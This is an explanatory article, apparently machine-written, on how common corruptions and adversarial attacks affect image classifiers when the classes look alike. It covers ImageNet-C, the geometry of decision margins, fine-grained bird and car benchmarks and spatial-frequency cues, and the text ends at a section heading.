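# Robustness of image classifiers to common corruptions when the classes look alike

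## Common corruptions and fine-grained classes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat", "fire engine" or "song sparrow". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and the best make few mistakes on photographs like those examples. They make more when the photograph is noisy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed, often in cases that give a person no trouble. Researchers call these changes common corruptions, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate despite them. There is some reason to expect accuracy to fall further when the classes look alike, because blur can hide the details that distinguish a song sparrow from other small brown birds, while a blurred fire engine is still easy to recognize.

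### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In a typical case from Adam Mickiewicz University lecture slides, the classifier takes in 3 × 224 × 224 numbers, or about 150,000, and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each class. It computes the scores through a stack of layers, each of which does a fairly simple computation on the output of the layer before it.

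Much of the research on corruptions uses convolutional networks. The first layer of such a network is a set of filters, which are small patches of weights, 11 pixels on a side in AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The network places each filter at many positions in the image, and at each position it multiplies every pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the image resembles the filter. After training, most first-layer filters respond to an edge at a particular angle or to a patch of colour. The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's output, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and stripes. Each further layer draws on a wider region of the image, and units near the end may respond to something like a beak or a wheel. The vector of numbers that a layer computes from an image is the image's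 *feature* at that layer. The *early layers* are the first few, which respond mainly to edges, colours and textures.

The last layer turns features into scores. It is usually a linear classifier, which the slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, write as $f(x,W) = Wx + b$. If $z$ is the feature vector that arrives at the last layer, the score of class $k$ is

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k,$$

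where $w_k$ holds one learned weight for every entry of $z$, and $b_k$ is a learned constant. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training adjusts all the weights together, those in the filters as well as those in the last layer, until the right class usually comes out on top. Newer designs such as vision transformers replace the sliding filters with another mechanism but typically keep this linear ending.

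The last layer computes the class scores from the feature vector $z$, not directly from the pixels. Fog can therefore make a correct prediction wrong only by changing $z$ so that some wrong class scores higher than the right one.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

A *common corruption* is a change to an image that no adversary chose and that is assumed to leave the correct label unchanged. Researchers usually test robustness to such changes with ImageNet-C, a dataset Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They made it by algorithmically applying fifteen types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that has long been the main benchmark for classifiers. The commonly used version of ImageNet, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*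 (2014), has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images.

| Group | Corruption | What produces it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light |
| Noise | Shot noise | The discrete nature of light |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | A frosted window or panel |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera in quick motion |
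| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera moving fast towards the object |
| Weather | Snow | Snowfall between camera and object |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| Weather | Fog | Fog around the object |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's own colour |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching or squeezing of small regions |
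| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Lossy storage of the file |

Each type comes at five levels of *severity*, from 1 (often barely noticeable) to 5 (drastic), giving 75 corrupted versions of every validation image and 3.75 million images in total. The algorithm varies corruptions that vary in nature, so every foggy image gets its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries a trace of JPEG compression.

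ImageNet-C is for testing only. A network trained on one kind of noise tends to do well on that noise and not much better on others, so a good score after such training would be weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the fifteen types and ask anyone who does to disclose it. For tuning a method, they supply four further types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

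Every corrupted picture has a clean original, so a classifier's accuracy on the two can be compared. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on the uncorrupted test images, and the *robustness gap* is clean accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted versions of the same images. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a different summary, the mean corruption error, which divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits their benchmark with making synthetic corruptions a standard test.

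The assumption that the label stays the same is somewhat doubtful at the highest severities. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's image representations, omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. That judgement concerns ImageNet's classes in general. With similar classes, the problem could begin at lower severities. A corruption may leave a bird recognizable as a bird but erase the one marking that separates its species from a similar one, so the label would still be correct but could not be determined from the image.

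### Adversarial perturbations and other shifts

Much of the literature on robustness concerns *adversarial perturbations*, which are a different thing. To make one, an attacker searches for a small change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that causes a particular classifier to err. A common corruption has no target, and the same fog falls on every classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas, which a little shorthand makes easier to read. Let $A(t)$ be the probability that the classifier still gives the right label after a change $t$ to the image. For a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, corruption robustness is an average:

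$$R_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\,[A(c)].$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum, taken over all perturbations $\delta$ that an attacker could add to the image while keeping their size $\|\delta\|$ below a small budget $b$:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \min_{\|\delta\| < b} A(\delta).$$

A classifier can have high average accuracy across random corruptions and low accuracy in the worst case, because the change that would fool it may almost never occur by chance. Results about adversarial attacks are therefore weak evidence about robustness to corruptions such as fog. In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies for the photographs a given classifier will process. ImageNet-C in effect weights its fifteen corruption types equally.

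Test images can also differ from the training data without any loss of quality. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list test sets of sketches, cartoons and drawings of ImageNet's classes, and others that vary pose, context or location. A drawing of a goldfish has no matching photograph that differs from it only in style. Corrupted test sets match the originals one-to-one, so any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption. However, fifteen synthetic effects cover only some of what can go wrong with a picture. Wang and colleagues describe later sets that broaden the range, including one with ten corruptions chosen to look as different from the original fifteen as possible, and ImageNet-3DCC, in which fog and blur depend on the depth of the scene.

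### Classes that differ in small details

*Fine-grained classes* are classes within one broad category that differ in small visual details. Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, attribute the difficulty of telling them apart to small variation between classes combined with large variation within them. Their example is four species of tern, a kind of seabird, that look much the same, although photographs of a single species differ in pose, scale and rotation. Classes of ordinary objects usually differ in which parts they have, such as a car's wheels or a person's legs. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), on fine-grained visual categorization, points out that fine-grained classes share their parts and differ in the shape or colour of those parts, for example in the length of a beak.

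Four datasets recur in work on the subject.

| Dataset | What the classes are | Classes | Images | Training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | Bird species | 200 | 11,788 | 5,994 / 5,794 |
| Stanford Cars | Make, model and year | 196 | 16,185 | 8,144 / 8,041 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 100 | 10,000 | 6,667 / 3,333 |
| Stanford Dogs | Dog breeds | 120 | 20,580 | 12,000 / 8,580 |

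CUB-200-2011 is the most popular fine-grained dataset. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* notes that some of its species are as different as pelicans and sparrows, while other pairs are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. About 4% of the labels are wrong, and correcting them in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* raised the accuracy of every method tested by two to three percentage points. Label errors therefore limit measured accuracy on clean images, whatever the classifier.

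The makers of a dataset of manufactured objects have to decide where one class ends and the next begins. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, Krause, Deng and colleagues started from a website's list of every type of car made since 1990, some of which differed only in the engine, and merged those whose example photographs were nearly identical. (They ended with 197 classes; the released dataset has 196.) In *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) merged models that nobody could tell apart from outside, so every remaining pair of variants differs visibly, though sometimes only slightly. The variants of the Boeing 737 differ mostly in length, which is hard to judge from a single photograph, and Maji and colleagues suggest that counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart. Heavy pixelation would presumably make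 the windows impossible to count.

*Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) describes the birds as small objects against cluttered backgrounds and the aircraft as large objects against fairly clean ones. A blur of fixed width therefore destroys more of a small bird than of an airliner that fills the frame.

All these photographs are cleaner than those a camera in the field would take. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, removed very blurry and noisy pictures of dogs by hand, and Maji and colleagues say their aircraft images are usually of very good quality. Accuracy on such clean images is almost no guide to performance in bad conditions, so researchers have made corrupted versions of the bird and car datasets. The bird and dog test images may also overlap with the data used to train the classifier, because most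 fine-grained classifiers start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Caltech, which hosts CUB-200-2011, warns of this overlap for its bird images, and Khosla and colleagues took their dog pictures from ImageNet.

### A matter of degree

ImageNet is itself partly fine-grained, so it is not a clean contrast to these four datasets, and any score on ImageNet-C already mixes easy distinctions with hard ones. In 2012 the organisers of ImageNet's yearly challenge replaced 90 of the 1,000 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) also counts about 60 bird species in ImageNet. Whether a task is fine-grained depends on the labels as much as on the photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) notes that people shown the dog pictures would mostly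 say "dog", and it groups ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories for a comparison with human observers.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, turned the idea into a number. They compute a feature for every image with a fixed network and pick the most central image of each class, its medoid. For each image $i$ they then rank all the medoids by their distance from it. If $R_i$ is the rank of the medoid of the image's own class, $m$ the average of $1/R_i$ over all the images and $k$ the number of classes, the granularity of the dataset works out as

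$$g = \frac{km - 1}{k - 1}.$$

The value is 1 when every image lies closest to its own class and falls towards 0 as other classes get closer, so a lower value means a more fine-grained dataset. The bird dataset is uneven by this measure. Cui and colleagues found that a subset of 46 of its 200 species is only as fine-grained as CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes. The value also depends on the network that supplies the features, so similarity between classes, measured this way, is partly a property of the classifier. Stanford Dogs scores as much coarser with features from a network trained on ImageNet, which includes 120 dog breeds, than with features from one trained on the wild plants and animals of iNaturalist. The order is reversed for a dataset of North American birds.

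Cui and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.998 between granularity and accuracy on clean images when they varied how finely they labelled the CIFAR images. Similar classes are harder to tell apart. Fine-grained datasets also tend to be small. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training images per species, while ImageNet has between 732 and 1,300 per class. A bird classifier will therefore usually score lower than a classifier of everyday objects in both clear and foggy conditions, so its lower score in fog doesn't prove that fog affects it more.

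Some recent evidence suggests that image models are more fragile when classes look alike. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that both vision-language models and large vision-only models were more vulnerable to perturbed features on fine-grained tasks than on generic ones. However, experimentally perturbing features differs from common corruptions such as fog, and the fine-grained tasks may have been harder to begin with. It is still unclear whether similarity between classes makes a classifier more fragile under common corruptions than we would expect from the difficulty of the task alone.

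## Why a small feature shift matters more between similar classes

Similar classes tend to have features that lie close together. Fog or blur shifts an image's features by roughly the same amount whether or not the classes are similar. The classifier's answer changes when the shift carries the features across the boundary with a rival class. Even a long shift can leave the answer unchanged if most of it doesn't move the features toward a boundary. The same fog should therefore make a classifier mistake song sparrows for other sparrows more often than fire engines for tabby cats.

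### When a shift changes the answer

Suppose that an image has features $z$, that class $a$ gets the top score, and that a corruption changes the features to $z + d$. The *feature shift* $d$ is the difference between the features of the corrupted image and those of its clean original. With a linear last layer, the lead of class $a$ over a rival $b$ becomes

$$(s_a - s_b) + (w_a - w_b)\cdot d,$$

where $s_a - s_b$ is the lead on the clean image. The constants $b_a$ and $b_b$ affect the clean lead but not the change in it. The rival overtakes class $a$ when

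$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot d < -(s_a - s_b).$$

Dividing both sides by the length of $w_a - w_b$ turns the condition into one about distances. The *margin*

$$m_{ab} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

is the distance from $z$ to the boundary on which the two classes tie. The answer flips from $a$ to $b$ when the shift carries the features more than $m_{ab}$ towards that boundary, measured at right angles to it. Movement parallel to the boundary has no effect on the lead. So a shift shorter than the margin can never cause the flip, and a longer one causes it only if enough of it points the right way.

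In a space with thousands of dimensions, only a small part of a random shift lies along any one direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that uses pixels instead of features, but the geometry is the same. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel value makes a linear classifier err 1% of the time, the boundary must be about 0.23 from the clean image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so a typical sample of that noise has a length of 5.54. The classifier still labels 99% of the noisy images correctly, even though the noise is more than twenty times as long as the distance to the boundary.

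Similar classes are also partly protected from feature shifts. Most of the evidence for a song sparrow is also evidence for other sparrows, so their weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ may well be close, in which case the same shift changes their score difference less. For example, one pair of classes might have a lead of 8 and $\|w_a - w_b\| = 4$, and another a lead of 2 and $\|w_a - w_b\| = 1$. Both margins are 2. A shift of 1.5 straight towards the boundary cuts the leads to 2 and 0.5, so neither answer changes, but a shift of 2.5 flips both. A narrow lead between two sparrows therefore doesn't prove that the answer is fragile. Fragility depends on the ratio of the margin to the shift along the direction that separates the two classes.

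### Two classes and a bell curve

A simple model shows how that ratio affects accuracy. Suppose that two equally common classes have centres a distance $D$ apart in feature space, with the boundary halfway between them. The features of each class scatter around its centre in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An image ends up on the wrong side if it strays more than $D/2$ towards the other centre, which happens with probability

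$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. (Ford and colleagues run the same relation backwards, from an error rate to a distance.)

The features of clean photographs vary because birds differ in pose and lighting. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$, and a corruption increases it to $\sigma = 2$ by adding an independent random shift to each image's features. Because variances add, the shift has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 - 1^2} \approx 1.7$.

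| Distance between centres, $D$ | Error with $\sigma = 1$ | Error with $\sigma = 2$ | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3 |

The same corruption lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points at $D = 2$ and by 6.5 points at $D = 6$, consistent with the argument. The loss peaks at about 16 points near $D = 2.7$ and shrinks as the classes get closer than that, because a classifier that is close to guessing on clean images has little accuracy left to lose. The comparison reverses when measured by the relative increase in error, since the corruption roughly doubles the error rate at $D = 2$ and multiplies it by about fifty at $D = 6$.

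A corruption may instead shift the features of every image in the same direction. If it moves them one unit towards one of the two classes and leaves the scatter at 1, the average error rises from 16% to 26% at $D = 2$ and from 0.1% to 1.1% at $D = 6$, so the closer pair again loses more accuracy.

Real bird classifiers have to distinguish many species, and each similar species adds a boundary that a shift can cross. With ten classes whose centres are all a distance $D$ apart, the wider scatter raises the error from 1% to 29% at $D = 6$, compared with 0.1% to 7% for two classes. At $D = 4$ the error rises from 12% to 52%, and at $D = 2$ from 52% to 75%. These are increases of 28, 40 and 23 points, so the loss is still greatest at an intermediate separation, but a larger one than with two classes. The margin argument therefore implies a larger loss for similar classes only while the classifier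 still separates them fairly well on clean images.

### Margins depend on the classifier too

If the centres of two classes are close together, the margins of an accurate linear classifier have to be small. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for two equally common classes and a linear classifier without a constant term. Let $\rho$ be the average distance from an input to the boundary, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ the mean inputs of the two classes, $M$ an upper limit on the length of any input vector, and $R$ the classifier's error rate. Then

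$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_a - \mu_b\| + 2MR.$$

When $R$ is near zero, the average margin can be at most slightly more than half the distance between the class means. The inputs can be pixels or the features that reach a last layer. Fawzi and colleagues add that two classes often have close means because each class varies so much internally, as fine-grained classes do.

However, the distance between the means in feature space depends partly on the network, and even with fixed inputs a more flexible classifier can be more robust than the bound allows. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the second point with images of 2 × 2 pixels. One class contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier has to rely on the brightness. It makes no mistakes on clean images, but a change of length 0.1 is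 enough to flip its answer. A quadratic classifier also makes no mistakes on clean images, but it can use the orientation of the line. Flipping its answer takes a change of length 0.71, about seven times as long, and that length stays the same however small the difference in brightness.

Something similar probably happens with birds, since how well a network separates species depends a good deal on its training. Yu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of several large image models. Accuracy with features from DINOv2-B was 8.08 points higher on CUB-200-2011 than with those from BEiT3-L, and 9.49 points higher on Stanford Dogs. DINOv2-B learned from unlabelled images partly by contrasting them with one another, while BEiT3-L, a larger network, learned by filling in hidden parts of its input. Moving to a larger version of DINOv2 added only 0.6 points on average. Accuracy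 and margin are different measures, but in the two-class model both depend on how far apart the centres are relative to the scatter.

A network could separate similar species by amplifying the differences between them, such as beak length. That moves the class centres apart, but blurring the beak then shifts the features further too. The added distance between classes helps only if that distance grows by a larger factor than the shift.

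### Does the shift depend on the classes?

In a frozen network, a photograph's features don't depend on whether it is labeled "bird" or "song sparrow", and neither does the shift that fog causes in them. Replacing broad labels with fine ones therefore leaves every shift unchanged but adds boundaries between species. If one network is trained on birds and another on everyday objects, the same corruption may shift their features by different amounts, so the shifts have to be measured.

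Larger feature shifts go with larger losses in accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine ordinary changes to images, including JPEG compression, fog and Gaussian noise, and measured how far the features of six models from OpenAI and Meta moved. Average accuracy on the altered images fell roughly linearly as the features moved further, so a simple regression could predict it. The size of the shift therefore helps predict accuracy averaged over many images, although its direction matters more for a single image.

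The shift can also be large compared with the differences between classes, even when the classes look nothing alike. *Robust-GCD* (2026) covers sorting unlabelled images into classes when some of the images are noisy. One of its tests uses the everyday classes of CIFAR-100 and features from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. In the classes that had no labels, the nearest neighbour was another noisy image for 100% of noisy images, compared with 25% expected by chance. SimGCD, an existing sorting method, grouped none of these noisy images with the clean images of their class.

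This doesn't show that a classifier trained with labels would fail. If noise moves all images together, parallel to the class boundaries, the noisy images form a separate region but stay on the correct sides of the boundaries. If noise instead pushes images across the boundaries by more than the distance between most classes, the classifier misclassifies both fire engines and sparrows, and similarity matters less. That would correspond to the top row of the table, where the classes are close together compared with the scatter and further damage lowers accuracy by only a few points.

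### An attack on birds and everyday objects

Yu and colleagues directly compared accuracy on birds and everyday objects under adversarial perturbations. They used CUB-200-2011 for the birds and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of animals, vehicles and other common things, for the everyday objects. The attack was *white-box*, meaning it made full use of the network's internal weights. It used projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

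| Model | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Points lost | CUB, clean | CUB, attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 93.05% | 50.76% | 42.3 | 88.95% | 24.94% | 64.0 |
| CoCa | 86.94% | 52.23% | 34.7 | 79.89% | 23.40% | 56.5 |
| DINOv2 | 93.38% | 42.39% | 51.0 | 91.64% | 25.94% | 65.7 |
| ImageNet-trained transformer | 89.81% | 72.15% | 17.7 | 88.83% | 73.85% | 15.0 |

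EVA-CLIP and CoCa learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from images alone. Under corruption, all three lost about 15 to 22 points more on birds than on everyday objects. The DINOv2 result is the most informative because its clean accuracy was less than 2 points lower on birds, yet it lost nearly 15 points more. A lower starting accuracy can hardly explain that difference.

Similarity between classes is only one of several possible explanations for the difference between the CUB and CIFAR-100 results. CUB has twice as many classes, so there are more wrong classes to confuse an image with. It also has far fewer training images per class, which gives the linear classifier less data for placing its boundaries. And the CIFAR-100 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, which may change how effective a pixel attack can be. A cleaner test would keep the bird photographs and vary only the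 labels, from species up to broader groups.

The ImageNet-trained transformer does not fit any simple version of the argument. Its losses of 15 to 18 points, which Yu and colleagues describe as minor, are not trivial, but they are much smaller than those of the other models and slightly smaller on birds than on everyday objects. The bird species were just as similar for this network as for the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that carefully labelled training data, which for ImageNet includes fine-grained classes, helped it distinguish similar categories. That would fit the idea that training can widen the margins between similar classes. Another possible explanation is that the attack worked less well on this network, since a method that follows gradients can get stuck where they are uninformative.

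### Pushing the confusing parts apart

The idea that attacks succeed because similar classes have neighbouring features goes back at least to *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020). Nakka and Salzmann looked at which parts of an image a network relied on when an attack fooled it. They attacked four photographs of a black-footed albatross, and a network with an attention mechanism, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others, misclassified all four as the closely related Laysan albatross. The network relied most on the beak for both species, and their beaks look alike.

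A second network, ProtoPNet, failed in more varied ways. ProtoPNet stores a set of learned feature vectors for each class, called prototypes, and compares regions of a new image with them. In one photograph it matched a wing to a beak prototype. In two others it matched background, such as water, that appears in pictures of many species. Nakka and Salzmann concluded that the regions that distinguish the classes were too close together in feature space, and that some of the evidence the network used was unrelated to the species.

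Their remedy changes the training. Let $x_t$ be the feature vector at location $t$ in the image, $a_t$ the attention the network gives to that location, and $p$ a prototype. Training minimises two extra terms,

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_t a_t \min_{p \,\in\, \text{own class}} \|x_t - p\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{separate}} = -\sum_t a_t \min_{p \,\notin\, \text{own class}} \|x_t - p\|^2.$$

During training, which uses no attacked images, $L_{\text{cluster}}$ pulls important regions towards the nearest prototype of their own class, and $L_{\text{separate}}$ pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other class. Training also applies the attention maps of other images in the same batch, which in practice gathers the background of each class into a single prototype that has almost no influence on the prediction.

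Nakka and Salzmann tested networks built on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | CUB, clean | CUB, attacked | Stanford Cars, clean | Stanford Cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| ProtoPNet with separation | 73.2% | 30.1% | 83.8% | 32.9% |
| Attention network | 78.0% | 11.7% | 91.2% | 6.9% |
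| Attention network with separation | 80.4% | 21.8% | 88.5% | 21.7% |

The method improved robustness to the attack in every case, and on birds it also improved clean accuracy. With the attention network, the usual defence of training on attacked images did worse on both robustness and clean accuracy. It lowered clean accuracy on birds to 54.9%, and accuracy under attack was 16.9%.

Nakka and Salzmann also tested the modified ProtoPNet on birds with one term left out at a time. Attention alone gave 13.8% accuracy under attack. Adding only the separation term lowered this to 0.0%, while adding only the clustering term raised it to 18.7% and adding both raised it to 30.1%. So pushing classes apart did not help by itself. This makes sense if robustness depends on the ratio $D/\sigma$, because the separation term rewards distance from other classes without keeping a class's own features together,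 and the scatter may have grown along with the distances.

The exact size of the improvement is doubtful. Nakka and Salzmann computed attacks on a separate VGG-16 network and tested their own network on the resulting images. Under these transferred attacks, the modified ProtoPNet classified only 15.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 22.9% for the ordinary version. An attacker who can see a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't, so the direct attack probably missed the smallest image changes that cause errors, and the 30.1% accuracy measured under it is probably too high. Nakka and Salzmann checked for this problem and reported that transferred attacks were less successful than direct ones, which is true of their networks built on ResNet-34, another standard design, but not of this one.

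### From attacks to fog and noise

An adversarial attack searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a class boundary, so it measures margins fairly directly. The experiments with birds are therefore evidence that the margins between similar classes are often small, at least in some networks. They are much weaker evidence about common corruptions, which are not chosen to change the classifier's prediction.

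Fawzi and colleagues found that the length of random noise a linear classifier can tolerate exceeds the average distance to its boundary by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, and noise that may change the answer at most 1% of the time, their bounds put the factor between about 120 and 410. They saw the same effect when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. An attack needed a change of length 0.08 on average, while random noise could reach 0.97. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the image, which it says includes modern deep networks.

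Halving the margin of a linear classifier also halves the random noise it can tolerate, regardless of this square-root factor. But because of the factor, a small margin can be harmless in practice. If a classifier can tolerate a hundred times more noise than any camera produces when separating two similar species, and three hundred times more when separating two dissimilar classes, it loses no accuracy on either pair.

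Ford and colleagues argue for a closer connection between robustness to attacks and robustness to noise. For several networks, they measured how much Gaussian noise it took to cause errors 1% of the time on an image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For most images, the two quantities were close to the relation that holds exactly for a linear classifier. For example, a model trained on ImageNet classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The linear relation predicts an error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Training on either attacked or noisy images improved robustness to both attacks and noise. Results from attacks therefore carry over to Gaussian noise to some extent, and Ford and colleagues recommend that defences against attacks also be tested on ImageNet-C.

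Many adversarial errors may have little to do with lookalike classes. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay mostly near that boundary, on images that people also find harder, which fits the margin argument well. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only attacked images that could have come from the task itself, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest lay mostly near the true boundary. These results are a reason for caution with the bird experiments, because a network may fail under attack for reasons unrelated to how similar two species are.

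Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed a case between random noise and worst-case attacks, in which an attacker can choose the worst change but only within a randomly chosen set of directions. Robustness in this case falls between the two extremes and depends on how many directions the attacker has. Corruptions such as fog, blur and compression fit none of these cases. Blur, for example, has no attacker, and its directions aren't random. It removes fine detail, and if the resulting shift points mainly along the directions that distinguish similar species, blur could do far more harm than random noise of the same length. But accuracy on sparrows might fall no more than accuracy on fire engines if blur mostly changes features that all sparrows share.

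## Which visual cues corruptions remove

A classifier separates two similar species by visual cues in the photograph, such as a stripe on the head or the colour of the bill. Blur can erase a thin stripe while hardly changing the bird's overall colour. Fog washes out the colours but may leave the stripe visible. How much a corruption lowers accuracy therefore depends on which cues it damages and which cues the classifier has learned to use.

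### Coarse and fine detail

*Spatial frequency* is the rate at which brightness or colour varies across an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The low frequencies carry broad areas of brightness and colour, such as a sky that fades slowly from pale to dark, and the high frequencies carry sharp edges, small marks and fine texture, such as the barring on a feather.

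Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured which spatial frequencies each corruption changes by subtracting clean CIFAR-10 images from their corrupted versions and breaking the result down by frequency. Gaussian noise was equally strong at all frequencies. Because natural images are weak at high frequencies, the noise is strongest there relative to the image. Blur mostly changed high frequencies, while fog and contrast mostly changed low ones.

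| Corruption | Frequencies most affected | Effect on visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, pixelation | High | Removes fine texture, sharp edges and small parts |
| Noise | All, but high ones most relative to the image | Hides small or faint marks under speckle |
| Fog, contrast | Low | Alters broad brightness and colour, and makes every detail fainter |
| Elastic transformation | Low and high | Bends and displaces small parts |

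JPEG compression saves space mainly by storing high frequencies less precisely, so it removes roughly the same cues as blur. Snow and frost cover parts of the image, so they can hide marks of any size.

People seem to need high frequencies more for fine distinctions than for broad ones. *Are All Types of Expertise Created Equal?* describes an experiment by the psychologists Harel and Bentin with filtered pictures of aeroplanes. Removing low or high frequencies did equal harm when people only had to recognize an aeroplane, but removing high frequencies did more harm when they had to make finer distinctions.

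Networks can use cues that people can't. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. With only low frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was above 30%. With only high frequencies left, the detail was almost invisible to people, but accuracy reached 50%.

### A tern in blur, noise and fog

Classifiers confuse some species, including the common tern and Forster's tern. In *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted class probabilities for photographs of two species. The distance was 0.52 for these two terns and 35.91 for the common tern and the American pipit, a brown songbird.

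In winter, the back of the head is dark on a common tern and pale on a Forster's tern. Suppose a photograph shows no other difference between them. The bird is 80 pixels long, the mark on its head is 8 pixels wide, and the dark and pale versions differ in brightness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If the blur has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, it multiplies the strength of a wave of length $\lambda$ pixels by

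$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}.$$

The mark can be treated as roughly half of a wave 16 pixels long, and the whole bird as half of a wave 160 pixels long. A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 4$ pixels leaves the mark with 29% of its contrast and the bird with 99%. At $\sigma = 8$, the mark keeps 0.7% and the bird 95%. The mark's contrast is then about 0.002, or half a step on the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so rounding will erase most of it. The bird is still easy to recognize as a tern at this level of blur. Pixelation has a similar effect once its blocks are wider than the mark.

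Noise leaves the mark in place but adds a random value to every pixel. A classifier can average some of this away, but less of it when the mark has fewer pixels, so weaker noise is enough to hide a small mark. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, its average over the 64 pixels of an 8 × 8 mark has a standard deviation of $0.4/\sqrt{64} = 0.05$, well below the contrast of 0.3. For a 2 × 2 mark, the standard deviation of the average is 0.2, which is close to the contrast.

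Fog mixes every pixel with pale grey. If it reduces all contrasts to 40% of the original, the contrast of the mark falls from 0.3 to 0.12 (about 31 brightness levels). The mark keeps its shape and position, and increasing the image's contrast would restore most of it. If only the loss of fine detail mattered, this much fog should reduce a tern classifier's accuracy less than heavy blur would.

### When fog does more harm than blur

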